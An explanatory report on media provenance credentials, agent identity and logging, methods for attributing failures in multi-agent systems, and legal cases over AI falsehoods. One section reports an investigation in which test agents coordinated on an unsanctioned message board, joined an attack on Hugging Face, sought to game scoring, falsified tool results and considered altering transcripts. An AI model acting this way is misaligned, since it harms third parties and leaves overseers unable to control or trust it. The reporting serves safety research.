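Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded runway with a camera that supports the standard. The camera attaches a record called a manifest, which begins with assertions, or statements about the picture. Two assertions are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created", and the other normally contains a hash that ties the manifest to the file. A second part, the claim, connects the assertions to the signer, and the camera then signs the claim.

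The photographer crops the picture in an editing program. The old hash no longer matches, so the program writes and signs a new manifest that names the original as a "parent". If she pasted in a bird from another photo, the manifest would list that photo as a "component". If she typed a prompt into an AI tool, it would list the prompt as an "input". The program checks the record of each earlier item and stores the result. Together the manifests form a derivation chain like the one Betty followed from the newspaper's chart, except that each step has a signature.

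The camera or the program can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed time-stamp. Certificates expire, and without the time-stamp the record stops being valid when the certificate does.

A reader who wants to check the picture opens it in a program called a validator:

| What the validator checks | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The protected part of the file hasn't changed since signing | Whether the camera photographed a flood or a screen |
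| Signature | Someone with this key signed the record | Whether that person had stolen the key |
| Certificate | A recognised authority vouched for the product | Who was using the product |
| Time-stamp | The record existed by that time | When the flood happened |

C2PA says that credentials don't indicate whether the recorded history is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that credentials also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Still, they would have helped with the five-year-old airport photo in the Community Notes example, because a timestamp from the original upload would have shown its age.

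The signature in this example belongs to the camera, not the photographer. A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature.

Text is harder to protect than pictures. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that signed metadata works only for structured documents such as PDF and Office files, and that paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text. C2PA allows a separate file to hold the manifest for plain text, but agents mostly exchange text and constantly reword it. Even if the help page were signed, A's summary would be a new, unsigned text, and A would have to sign it and name the page as its source.

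### Whose signatures count

Anyone can make a certificate and use it to produce mathematically correct signatures, so validators consult the C2PA trust list, which contains the authorities that may issue certificates to approved products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a second list for time-stamping authorities. A product must pass C2PA's conformance programme before it can receive a certificate from a listed authority. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on C2PA's steering committee, so some of the companies whose products need approval also help run the body that grants it.

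The coalition froze an earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026, but its own Verify tool kept using it. Validators may consult both lists during the transition as long as they distinguish between them.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that approval guarantees little. They report that it rests largely on companies' statements about their own products, and that the programme examines neither how the products work nor their source code. C2PA describes a stricter process, with evidence of conformance and published security requirements. Both accounts can be right if the companies supply the evidence themselves.

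Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III would sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one approved validator still showed the signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The specification recommends storing a certificate's status in the manifest but doesn't require validators to check for revocation.

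Time-stamps were also weak because nothing in the signed data refers to them, so Golaszewski and colleagues could replace one without detection. They also found that an image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. C2PA's solution to certificate expiry is to add a time-stamp beforehand, but someone has to remember to do it.

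Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of these faults look repairable, since the underlying cryptography is sound. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### What survives an upload

Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe has since built them into its creative software, and several image generators attach them. When a file loses its credentials, it is usually later, when people share it.

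For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted one video from OpenAI's generator Sora on eight platforms, all of which removed its credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers, in a description they had to click to see, which called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

Indicator ran a larger test the same month, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* later tested more than 200 items and found improvement on every platform except Instagram. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't seem to be adding credentials to its own generator's output.

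These tests measure different things. A platform can read the credentials, label the post and then delete the record, so viewers see a label but can't inspect the history behind it. Some platforms also read the data for internal purposes without showing it to anyone.

At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half the pictures on a site are AI-generated and the site never mislabels a genuine one. At LinkedIn's 67% detection rate, an unlabelled picture still has a 25% chance of being AI-generated. At Instagram's 14%, the chance is 46%, barely below the initial 50%. Forgers can lower these detection rates by choosing tools that add no mark.

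A signed record of origin can be lost very easily. The Decoder saved a Sora video with a right-click and got a copy without credentials. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a video that still had its credentials, the chatbot wrongly answered that there were none.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest elsewhere and hide an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark. If a platform strips the manifest, a validator can use the watermark to find the copy. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising route to reliable checks. A validator can also find the copy using a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the picture looks, but similar pictures may match, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Watermarks can fail as well. According to the EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters, Meta has acknowledged that heavy cropping may remove the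 signal from its watermark.

Attackers can also use the system against genuine pictures, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. For example, someone could retouch a corner of a real photo of police violence with an AI tool and post it with its new, valid AI record. A platform that displayed only "made with AI" would discredit the whole photo. Young and colleagues therefore want validators to show which part of the picture was edited.

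### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this, with lighter rules for art and satire. Organisations must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Chatbot providers must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

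These duties apply from 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. A voluntary code of practice accompanies the duties. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark because neither was enough alone.

Article 50 puts the duty to mark on the company behind the generator, so it doesn't itself stop a social network from stripping the mark. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses that gap. It will require large platforms to make information about AI generation or editing "conspicuously available", The Washington Post reports.

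### Credentials for agents

In a store where agents write everything, readers need to know which agent wrote an entry and on whose behalf, so a mark that identifies text as AI-generated is of little use. Marchal and colleagues at Google propose that each agent carry a signed credential with details such as its owner or developer, model version and main training data. A system could use the credential to limit the agent to the tools it needs, and a person would have to approve any wider access.

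They also propose a standard format for messages between agents. If agent D asked B for the file limit, a permanent log would record D's question, its credential and its purpose. B's signed answer would include its sources and how it had weighed them. If C gave a different limit, a verifier agent could examine both logs and decide, and its reasoning would also go into the log.

The verifier would be useful if C had tried an upload and B had only read the help page. But if both had read the page, they would agree on 500 MB and nobody would call the verifier.

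Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries" as an outside standard of comparison. These would be protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge, checked by people and maintained by libraries, universities and heritage organisations. At least on settled subjects, they could supply the independent evidence that a store full of copies lacks. They would be less useful for an upload limit that may change next spring, and the curators would have to decide which disputed claims to include.

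These are all proposals that Marchal and colleagues haven't built or tested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, announced in September 2026, similarly calls for standard agent IDs and registries of models.

### KYA, a log that its owner could rewrite

KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is working open-source software for some of these tasks. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes the software and tests of it run by its developer, Veldt Labs, where Quadri works. The software records agents' prompts, answers, tool calls and human approvals. It also hashes 18 settings of each agent, including its instructions, tools and model, so a company can detect if someone swaps the model after approval. This check would miss a change in the model's behavior if the provider kept the same model name.

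The log is tamper-evident, meaning that a check can reveal changes to past entries. As in ContextNest, each entry $e_i$ gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

$$h_i=\text{HMAC}_K(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

HMAC is a kind of hash that mixes in a secret key *K*. The two bars join the earlier code to the new entry. Unlike in ContextNest, someone who edits an entry can't recompute the codes without the key. In a test with 20 processes writing about 1,800 operations a second, every log still passed.

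Unlike a signature, HMAC uses the same key to create a code and to check it, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. The company that operates the agents holds the key, so a bank whose agent wrongly rejected a loan could rewrite the log and recompute every code after the change. Quadri writes in one passage that the operator can't do this, but assumes in the threat model that the operator is trustworthy, and leaves a log that no single party can forge to future work. The operator could regularly post the latest code to a log that someone else runs, so that a rewritten history would no longer match the posted code.

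KYA also gives each agent, user and automated service a trust score, which starts at 50. An agent loses 3 points for trying to use a tool outside its permitted list, 10 for leaking data and 15 for trying to access another customer's data. KYA classes an agent as blocked if its score falls below 15. If an agent delegates work to another that breaks the rules, the delegating agent loses the points, so it can't protect its score by passing on risky jobs.

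This score mostly reflects whether agents follow rules. KYA can also log answers that another program flags as unsupported. But recording the 500 MB limit would not lower agent A's score, because the help page supports that limit.

In the developer's test of 1,200 attack prompts, KYA blocked or flagged 1,068, or 89%. Flagged actions still went ahead, so the share it stopped is lower. Most of the attacks it missed unfolded over several messages. No independent group has reported a test of KYA. Its penalties are based on expert judgment, published guidance and the developer's attack tests, not on records of real incidents.

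### Doubt, surveillance and gaps

Marchal and colleagues concede that their infrastructure would address "transparency rather than veracity". Young and colleagues respond to the same limit by arguing that people can judge the signer. A signature gives people good reason to trust a storm warning if it belongs to a national weather service with a good record, but almost no reason if it belongs to a company nobody has heard of. This approach works for signers with a reputation but helps less with a new agent, even one with a valid credential.

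Signing may also harm people who don't sign. Marchal and colleagues warn that someone could use the absence of a record to cast doubt on genuine material. For example, a witness with an old phone may have the only footage of an attack, and the accused government could question it because it has no credentials. Platforms can reduce this harm by treating unsigned material as unknown, not suspect. That policy becomes harder to defend as more people sign, because suspecting unsigned footage is more reasonable when most genuine footage is signed.

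The privacy problem already affects C2PA's design. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location outside the protected part of the file so that users can remove it before sharing. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location there, and an approved validator displayed it without warning. C2PA also made revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, since an online check can reveal to the certificate authority which signer's material someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that these compromises are unnecessary because readers could download a whole list of revoked certificates, and additional signatures could let a photographer remove the location without leaving it open to forgery.

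The privacy risk is greater for agents because the proposed logs would include the purpose of each question. A person who asks an agent about an abortion clinic or a divorce lawyer would leave a signed trail across several companies. A credential that names only the company operating the agent would reduce the risk, though that company would still know who had asked. Courts or regulators could demand the user's name from that company in a specific case, but other agents would never receive it.

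Partial adoption may be the hardest problem to solve, since one company that strips records removes them for everyone who receives the content afterwards. Marchal and colleagues call for common standards and regulation, and Article 50 is a start. But a law can't make a forger use a compliant generator, and anyone can strip a record by taking a screenshot. Signing genuine material has better prospects than marking fakes, because a newsroom or a bank wants people to recognise its documents and so has a reason to keep the signature intact, while a forger wants to remove the mark.

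## Finding which agent introduced an error

A signed log can prove which agent wrote each entry, but if the final result is wrong, someone still has to work out which agent caused the error and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. Engineers need the answer to decide what to repair, and a company may need it to explain a failure to a customer.

### One log, three culprits

Suppose a company's agents are writing a guide for customers, and the storage service has corrected its help page, which now gives the true limit of 50 MB. The log has three steps:

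| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Opens the help page, misreads 50 MB and reports 500 MB |
| 2 | Checker | Finds an old note in the team's store that also gives 500 MB, and approves the figure |
| 3 | Writer | Publishes the guide with a limit of 500 MB |

The researcher's misreading was the first error. The writer had the last chance to stop it, because nobody looked at the guide between step 3 and its release to customers. To find the change that would have repaired the result, an engineer could rerun the process from step 1 with the figure corrected to 50 MB. The checker would trust the old note again and change the figure to 500 MB, leaving the guide wrong. If the engineer instead made the checker open the help page, the guide would be right. By this test the checker is at fault, and a company that replaced only the researcher would publish the same mistake again.

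Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the repair test into a definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is a "decisive error" if

$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

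Which agent gets the blame depends largely on what happens after the corrected step. In the definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the later agents also act correctly, the checker would no longer fall back on its old note, and the blame would return to the researcher. Even a harmless mistake could then count as decisive, because the run will succeed if every later action is correct. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a looser definition, the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which would also point to the researcher.

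### Running the log again

Counterfactual replay applies the repair test directly. An engineer restores the system to its state just before a step, changes one action and lets the agents continue. Language models can respond differently each time, so a single replay proves little. A better measure compares two success rates:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{action corrected})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{action kept})$$

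Suppose the engineer replays the guide ten times with the checker's approval left in place, and it comes out right once, because the writer happened to open the help page. With the checker corrected, it comes out right nine times, an effect of 80 percentage points. If correcting the researcher gives two successes in ten instead of one, the difference could easily be luck.

Replaying a run takes a lot of compute, and some steps can't be repeated. A web page may have changed since the original run, and an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

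Removing entries one at a time can miss the cause of an error when the store holds copies. If three entries all give 500 MB, removing any one leaves two others, and the agent gives the same wrong answer. Each entry then seems to have had no effect, although together they caused the mistake. The engineer would have to remove all three at once, which requires knowing that they are copies.

### The Who&When benchmark

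Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents on practical questions from two existing tests, GAIA and AssistantBench. Software assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other team, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed system of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

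Three experts labelled the runs. Each took a third of the logs, named one agent and one step per log, and marked 15 to 30% of their labels as doubtful. They compared their views on the doubtful labels and discussed the remaining disagreements until everyone was persuaded. Each then checked another's work. The process took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, partly because the experts had to visit the websites that the agents had used. The labels are therefore careful human judgments, made without replaying the runs, of what a correction would have changed.

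The benchmark's first tests used GPT-4o as the investigator, with three ways of reading a log. The model could read the whole log at once and name an agent and a step. It could go through the log step by step and stop at the first mistake it saw. Or it could repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake, until one step remained. The following results are from the tests in which the model didn't know the correct answer to the original question:

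| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, every method did worse than guessing at finding the step. The step-by-step method also did worse than guessing at naming the agent, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the methods beat the random baseline on that task. Knowing the correct answer helped, raising the step-by-step method's accuracy at finding the step to 25.5% on short logs. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages over all these conditions, each from a different method.

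The differences on long logs are uncertain because the sample is small. The gap between 8.8% and 3.5% is only three logs out of 58. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, the three methods almost never identified the correct step.

The methods are more useful when an investigator doesn't need the exact step. On the long logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. Across the long logs as a whole, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to blame that agent for a particular failure.

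The methods also work better together. When GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent and then checked that agent's steps one by one, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs. The combined method used nearly nine times as much text as reading the log once.

### Newer methods

Researchers have built tools specifically to find which agent introduced an error. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, one such tool, AgenTracer, is a small language model based on the open model Qwen3-8B and trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. It reads a log of any length, writes out its reasoning and names a step as the source of the error.

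*StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step's text into numbers. A second program then looks for abrupt changes during the run, giving extra weight to early steps. On Who&When, StepFinder reportedly beats methods based on language models' judgments and takes far fewer resources to run. This approach should suit a run that suddenly goes off course. It may do worse on the researcher's misreading, because a log entry that gives 500 MB looks as ordinary as one that gives 50 MB.

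Another method, EMFA, follows how an error spreads from step to step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that EMFA finds the right step more often than the other methods tested on both parts of Who&When. All the methods are still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. On some longer logs, EMFA and an earlier method, CHIEF, became less accurate at naming the agent, possibly because they look for particular patterns of failure and miss others.

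Long logs remain difficult for newer tools. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested its method, AgentLocate, with a small Qwen model. On the short logs, most guesses from every method fell within five steps of the correct step, which is easy when a log has only ten steps. On the long logs, many guesses were more than 30 steps off, though AgentLocate had more near misses than the other methods.

Accuracy at naming the agent can also make a method look better than it is. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong action. A newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), still requires methods to name one agent and one step, though it also gives credit for close answers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests that methods could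 instead return a chain of several causes. A chain would be more useful for the customer guide, because the company needs to fix both the researcher's reading and the checker's old note.

### What the log leaves out

Better methods can't recover information that nobody recorded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and groups the links in a log by how each was made. The software records some links, such as which tool an agent called and what the tool returned. A person or a model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest, for instance by citing a source, and these are the weakest.

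Many of the questions an investigator cares about concern links that the software can't record:

| Question | What a good log contains | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which memory affected the answer? | The entries that the agent retrieved | Running the agent again without them |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | The evidence and the claim | Reading and comparing both |
| What did another agent's message contribute? | The message, its writer and its time | Running the agent again without the message |
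| Why did the agent act? | The agent's written explanation | Changing the stated reason and seeing whether the action changes |

The information that influences an agent's action may not be the information that supports it. A false memory may cause an action without justifying it, and a good source in the agent's input may go unused. Wang and colleagues also point out that a log can record that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Any claim that a particular agent is responsible is therefore an inference, including the labels used by AgenTracer and by Aegis, a related project.

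None of the benchmarks in the review tests the whole chain from source to outcome. Wang and colleagues may have missed some material, because they searched by following citations from 15 starting works and no independent second reader checked their classifications.

### When an agent explains itself

Many agents write out their reasoning, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is only more text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model may cite a passage it never used, or act on a memory it never mentions. This fits the earlier experiments by Choudhary and by Li and colleagues, in which models often failed to name what they had relied on.

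A citation needs separate checks of whether the source supports the claim and whether the writer took the claim from that source. Suppose the writer cites the help page for the 500 MB limit. Anyone who opens the page will see that it doesn't support the figure. But if the writer had published the correct limit of 50 MB, the page would support it even if the writer had taken the number from somewhere else. The second check hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the guide is right, but an engineer needs it to find every agent that relied on a bad note.

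An agent's stated reasons are still useful because they help an investigator choose which steps to replay and sometimes reveal an error directly, as when the agent writes that it skipped a check. The investigator should treat them as fallible evidence, since an agent may be mistaken about why it acted.

### A real investigation: 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

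OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spend six days there examining what had happened. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information and limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

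#### The records

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

Their first sets of transcripts were far from complete. After receiving about 285, they picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely agent. With only the first transcripts, they could easily have blamed the agents they had transcripts for.

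The transcripts gave a rough start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In tests on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such an error could reverse the order of two messages and make a copy look like the original.

#### A false belief about the scoring

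The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They didn't submit those answers, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. METR concludes that they were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed.

METR traced this belief to the agents' reading of a research paper about ExploitGym, and also found a message that passed it on. PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board, gave its notes to a successor with a larger budget and described the scoring as strict. The successor then organised hundreds of agents, many of whom looked for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. While the successor was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

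The successor is thus a good candidate for the agent that did most to spread the effort, but it didn't introduce the error. PHASEONE10841 may not have introduced it either, since other agents had discussed the same paper. Those agents may have understood the paper correctly and been wrong only in assuming that OpenAI used the same scoring. An agent that had read both the paper and the board could have formed the mistaken belief from either, and its transcript may not show which.

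Other false beliefs didn't last as long. The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. The theory lost support when agents soon reported resets it couldn't explain. Later, one agent saw two waves of resets, predicted a third and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time. The investigators could trace this mistaken forecast from the agent that made it to the agents that acted on it.

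Feedback probably explains the difference. Every agent could see whether a reset had happened, but its run ended when it submitted an answer, so it normally didn't learn how the scoring worked.

Agents were also unreliable sources on where ideas came from. PHASEONE10841 thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own first message had inspired them. In another case, two agents do seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. METR could tell that a later agent had copied the idea because it mentioned the "new convention" in its reasoning.

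Some beliefs had no traceable origin. Several agents thought that Hugging Face might host part of their own test, and METR couldn't determine why or whether they had a good reason to think so.

#### What stayed uncertain

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the examples METR found were small and obvious trials, but its search missed some known cases, and a more careful forgery would be harder to notice. One agent also accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

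The copy of the board may not be perfect either. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thinks they probably didn't change anything important.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the analyst agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing and made its behaviour sound better than it was. One analyst agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Small changes in the question also changed the results. A strict search put the share of agents interested in altering their transcripts at 20%, while looser searches put it at about 50%.

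Most importantly, the investigators couldn't replay the main events. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and METR had no access to it. The investigators therefore couldn't remove a message and see whether an agent would still have joined the attack.

The evidence for why agents joined therefore comes from what they wrote. An analyst model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. By its labels, 97 wanted to learn about or reach the scoring program, 25 had received an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely. The agents were often frank in their reasoning about breaking the rules, which makes it more believable, but it can't show how much an assignment mattered to an agent that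 was also curious about the scoring.

Some errors have causes outside the agents. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR found that these tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. A method that must attribute every error to one agent and one step cannot identify a broken task as the cause.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes that the investigation didn't examine how training had produced this behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs where possible, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

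## Who answers when an AI system states a falsehood

An engineer who traces a false claim to one agent at one step still doesn't know who has to correct it or pay for the damage, because an agent owns nothing and can't be sued. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have begun to decide cases about false statements by AI systems. The outcomes have mostly depended on who published the statement, who had been warned that it might be false, who relied on it, and what harm the claimant could prove.

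### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

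In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the statement.

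Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "remarkable". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

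Poor evidence hurt Air Canada too. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it offered no figure for the reduced fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The award was 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers put the two tickets at $1,630.36, but the prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be ten dollars short.)

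The case is a weak guide to what happens when a language model makes something up, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

Reliance also mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, this time in the company's favour. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrongly answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with him, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Walters sued for defamation in 2023, and Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, dismissed the case without a trial on 19 May 2025.

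Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters hadn't shown that the journalist believed the claim. The journalist admitted to distrusting it and soon found that it was untrue, according to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* Cason also noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about possible errors, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

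OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, writes that Cason also dismissed the case because Walters failed to prove any fault by OpenAI, even negligence, and couldn't recover damages. Because there were several grounds for dismissal, the case doesn't settle what would happen if a reader believed a false answer and acted on it.

The finding on fault may matter more in later cases. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that Cason rejected automatic liability for every falsehood a model generates. Goldman also reads the decision as implying that a developer that tries to prevent fabricated answers can never act with "actual malice". To win a defamation case, American public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

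### Google's summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a model writes and Google displays above its ordinary search results. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of customers cancelling. The customers had read on Google that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued the company. Bensinger reports that Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success, then sued for defamation along with four of its officers. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) notes that the suit also covers Google's autocomplete suggestions.

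According to the complaint, Google's summary cited several sources, none of which contained the claim. In March 2025 one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business. Wolf River's allegations remain unproven. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, and nobody had yet ruled on whether Google defamed the company.

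A court in Munich has ruled on a similar summary. When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with other companies, and its main source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher complained to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address the publisher had used, and pointed to an online form. The publisher filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

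On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Germany's highest civil court had earlier limited the liability of search engines, reasoning that they only help people find other people's pages, can't check all of those pages, and are essential for using the internet. The Munich judges decided that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI Overviews, because Google's model writes its own text, Google can compare that text with its source pages, and people can search the web without AI Overviews.

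Google argued that users can check the summary by following its links. The judges compared this to a newspaper, which answers for a false headline on its front page even if the article inside corrects it. They added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. They were also concerned that if Google were not liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claim.

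Under German law, the publisher could get this order without proving that Google was at fault. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites weren't enough. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed and told readers not to confuse the companies, but the judges still saw a risk that the claims would be repeated because Google had given no binding promise not to repeat them. The publisher hadn't asked for compensation.

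Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate and that people can verify them (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Tech Times reported that Google said in June it would appeal the German ruling (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

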